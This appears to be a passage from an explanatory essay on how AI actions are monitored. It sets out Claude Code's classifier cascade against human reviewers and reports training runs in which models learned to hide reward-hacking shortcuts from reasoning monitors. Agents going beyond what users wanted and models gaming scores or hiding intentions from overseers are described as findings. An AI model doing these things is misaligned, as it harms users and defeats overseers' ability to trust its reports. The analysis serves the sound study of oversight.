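In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full cascade wrongly flagged 0.4%, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The second stage therefore upheld about 4.7% of the first stage's false alarms. If the second check in the example did the same, about 235 false flags would remain instead of 50, and precision would be 27%. This is only a rough indication, because the test used programming commands rather than conversations about weapons.

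The second stage also let more dangerous actions through, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a project may not mean for it to overwrite the project's history.

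Checks that work in different ways should share fewer mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. They measured this on attempted attacks, so it mainly indicates that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks, and doesn't show that they raise false alarms on different harmless questions. Their system also averages the two scores, so a very high score from the probe can outweigh a lower score from the classifier.

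### People as the second check

Anthropic's figures from Claude Code also show how well people do the same job. By default, the agent used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval.

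Even careful users can have a high approval rate, because a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands if 999 in 1,000 are safe. Users' settings are better evidence of carelessness. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and almost half of the active command-line users had written rules to approve certain commands automatically. Most of those rules were broad enough to let nearly any command through.

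To measure the reviewers directly, Anthropic had a research vendor run a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. A university could test its own reviewers in a similar way by planting an innocent essay with an invented high score. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic also gave the commands to its classifier. The table is calculated from the totals Anthropic published.

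| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

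The table can also be used to check whether the testers' errors were independent of the classifier's. If they were, the testers should have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 16, but they caught 6. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so these testers would have been almost useless as a second check.

People working on their own projects have more to lose than paid testers and may read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing the requests. Since August 14, new sessions on most of its paid individual and team plans have used the classifier by default. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

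The classifier did much worse in an outside test with deliberately varied and often vague instructions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the results from 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up old files or cancelling a job. The system stopped 27 of 142 dangerous actions, a recall of 19%, and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. A language model labelled the actions and people did some checking, but many labels must have depended on how much permission a vague request implies.

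By the reported rates, 51 of the 115 dangerous actions that the system missed never reached the classifier, because earlier rules had already allowed them. Auto mode allows some actions without a check, including changes to files within the project. Later checks in a cascade can't catch actions that earlier rules let through, so those rules limit the recall of the whole system.

False alarms are less disruptive in Claude Code than in a chatbot. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. It returns the decision to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. When a chatbot's answer stops halfway, the user has to work out what went wrong alone and, as with an AI-writing flag, has no matching source to inspect.

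### When a penalty reaches the model's reasoning

A refusal doesn't change the weights of the model that a classifier guards, unless the company also uses the classifier's verdicts in training. Users can learn from a refusal and rephrase their requests.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. They learn partly by attempting tasks that a program scores, and sometimes they find a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning in one training run. Afterwards the model mentioned shortcuts less often but didn't take fewer, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

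*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report about a small run that was not part of any production model. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. A monitor that checked only for those words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

If those signs rose in line with the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that relies on the model to mention its shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end.

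*CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports a similar outcome from an earlier OpenAI experiment. A model could spot another model's cheating far better from its written reasoning than from its actions alone. Including the monitor's verdict in the training reward helped at first, but under heavier training the monitored model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

Misleading reasoning can have causes other than a penalty aimed at reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described an honest attempt. Its training used a common penalty, unrelated to monitoring, for drifting too far from the original model. Google's evidence is stronger because it included a comparison. In a similar run where the written reasoning was no longer included in the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts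 at about the same rate.

The result resembles what students do when they reword highlighted passages until a similarity score falls. In both cases the penalty applies to a visible sign of the behaviour, and removing the sign is easier than changing the behaviour. Students lower the score deliberately, but a model can do so without knowing about the score or intending to lower it, because training strengthens whatever earns a better score, including reasoning that doesn't mention the shortcut. The effect is also broader than rewording one essay, because a change in the model's weights can affect every answer it gives afterwards.

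A university that shows students their plagiarism scores should expect them to react. A company can address the same problem in a model by keeping a monitor's verdicts out of training and using them only to observe the model. Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Monitoring actions relies less on the written reasoning. The classifier in Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes everything else the agent writes so that a plausible excuse can't influence the classifier's decision. The classifier can then block a harmful command even if the reasoning behind it looks innocent. But it can't detect a harmful plan made up of commands that each look harmless. A monitor that reads the reasoning might detect such a plan, as long as the model still writes it there.
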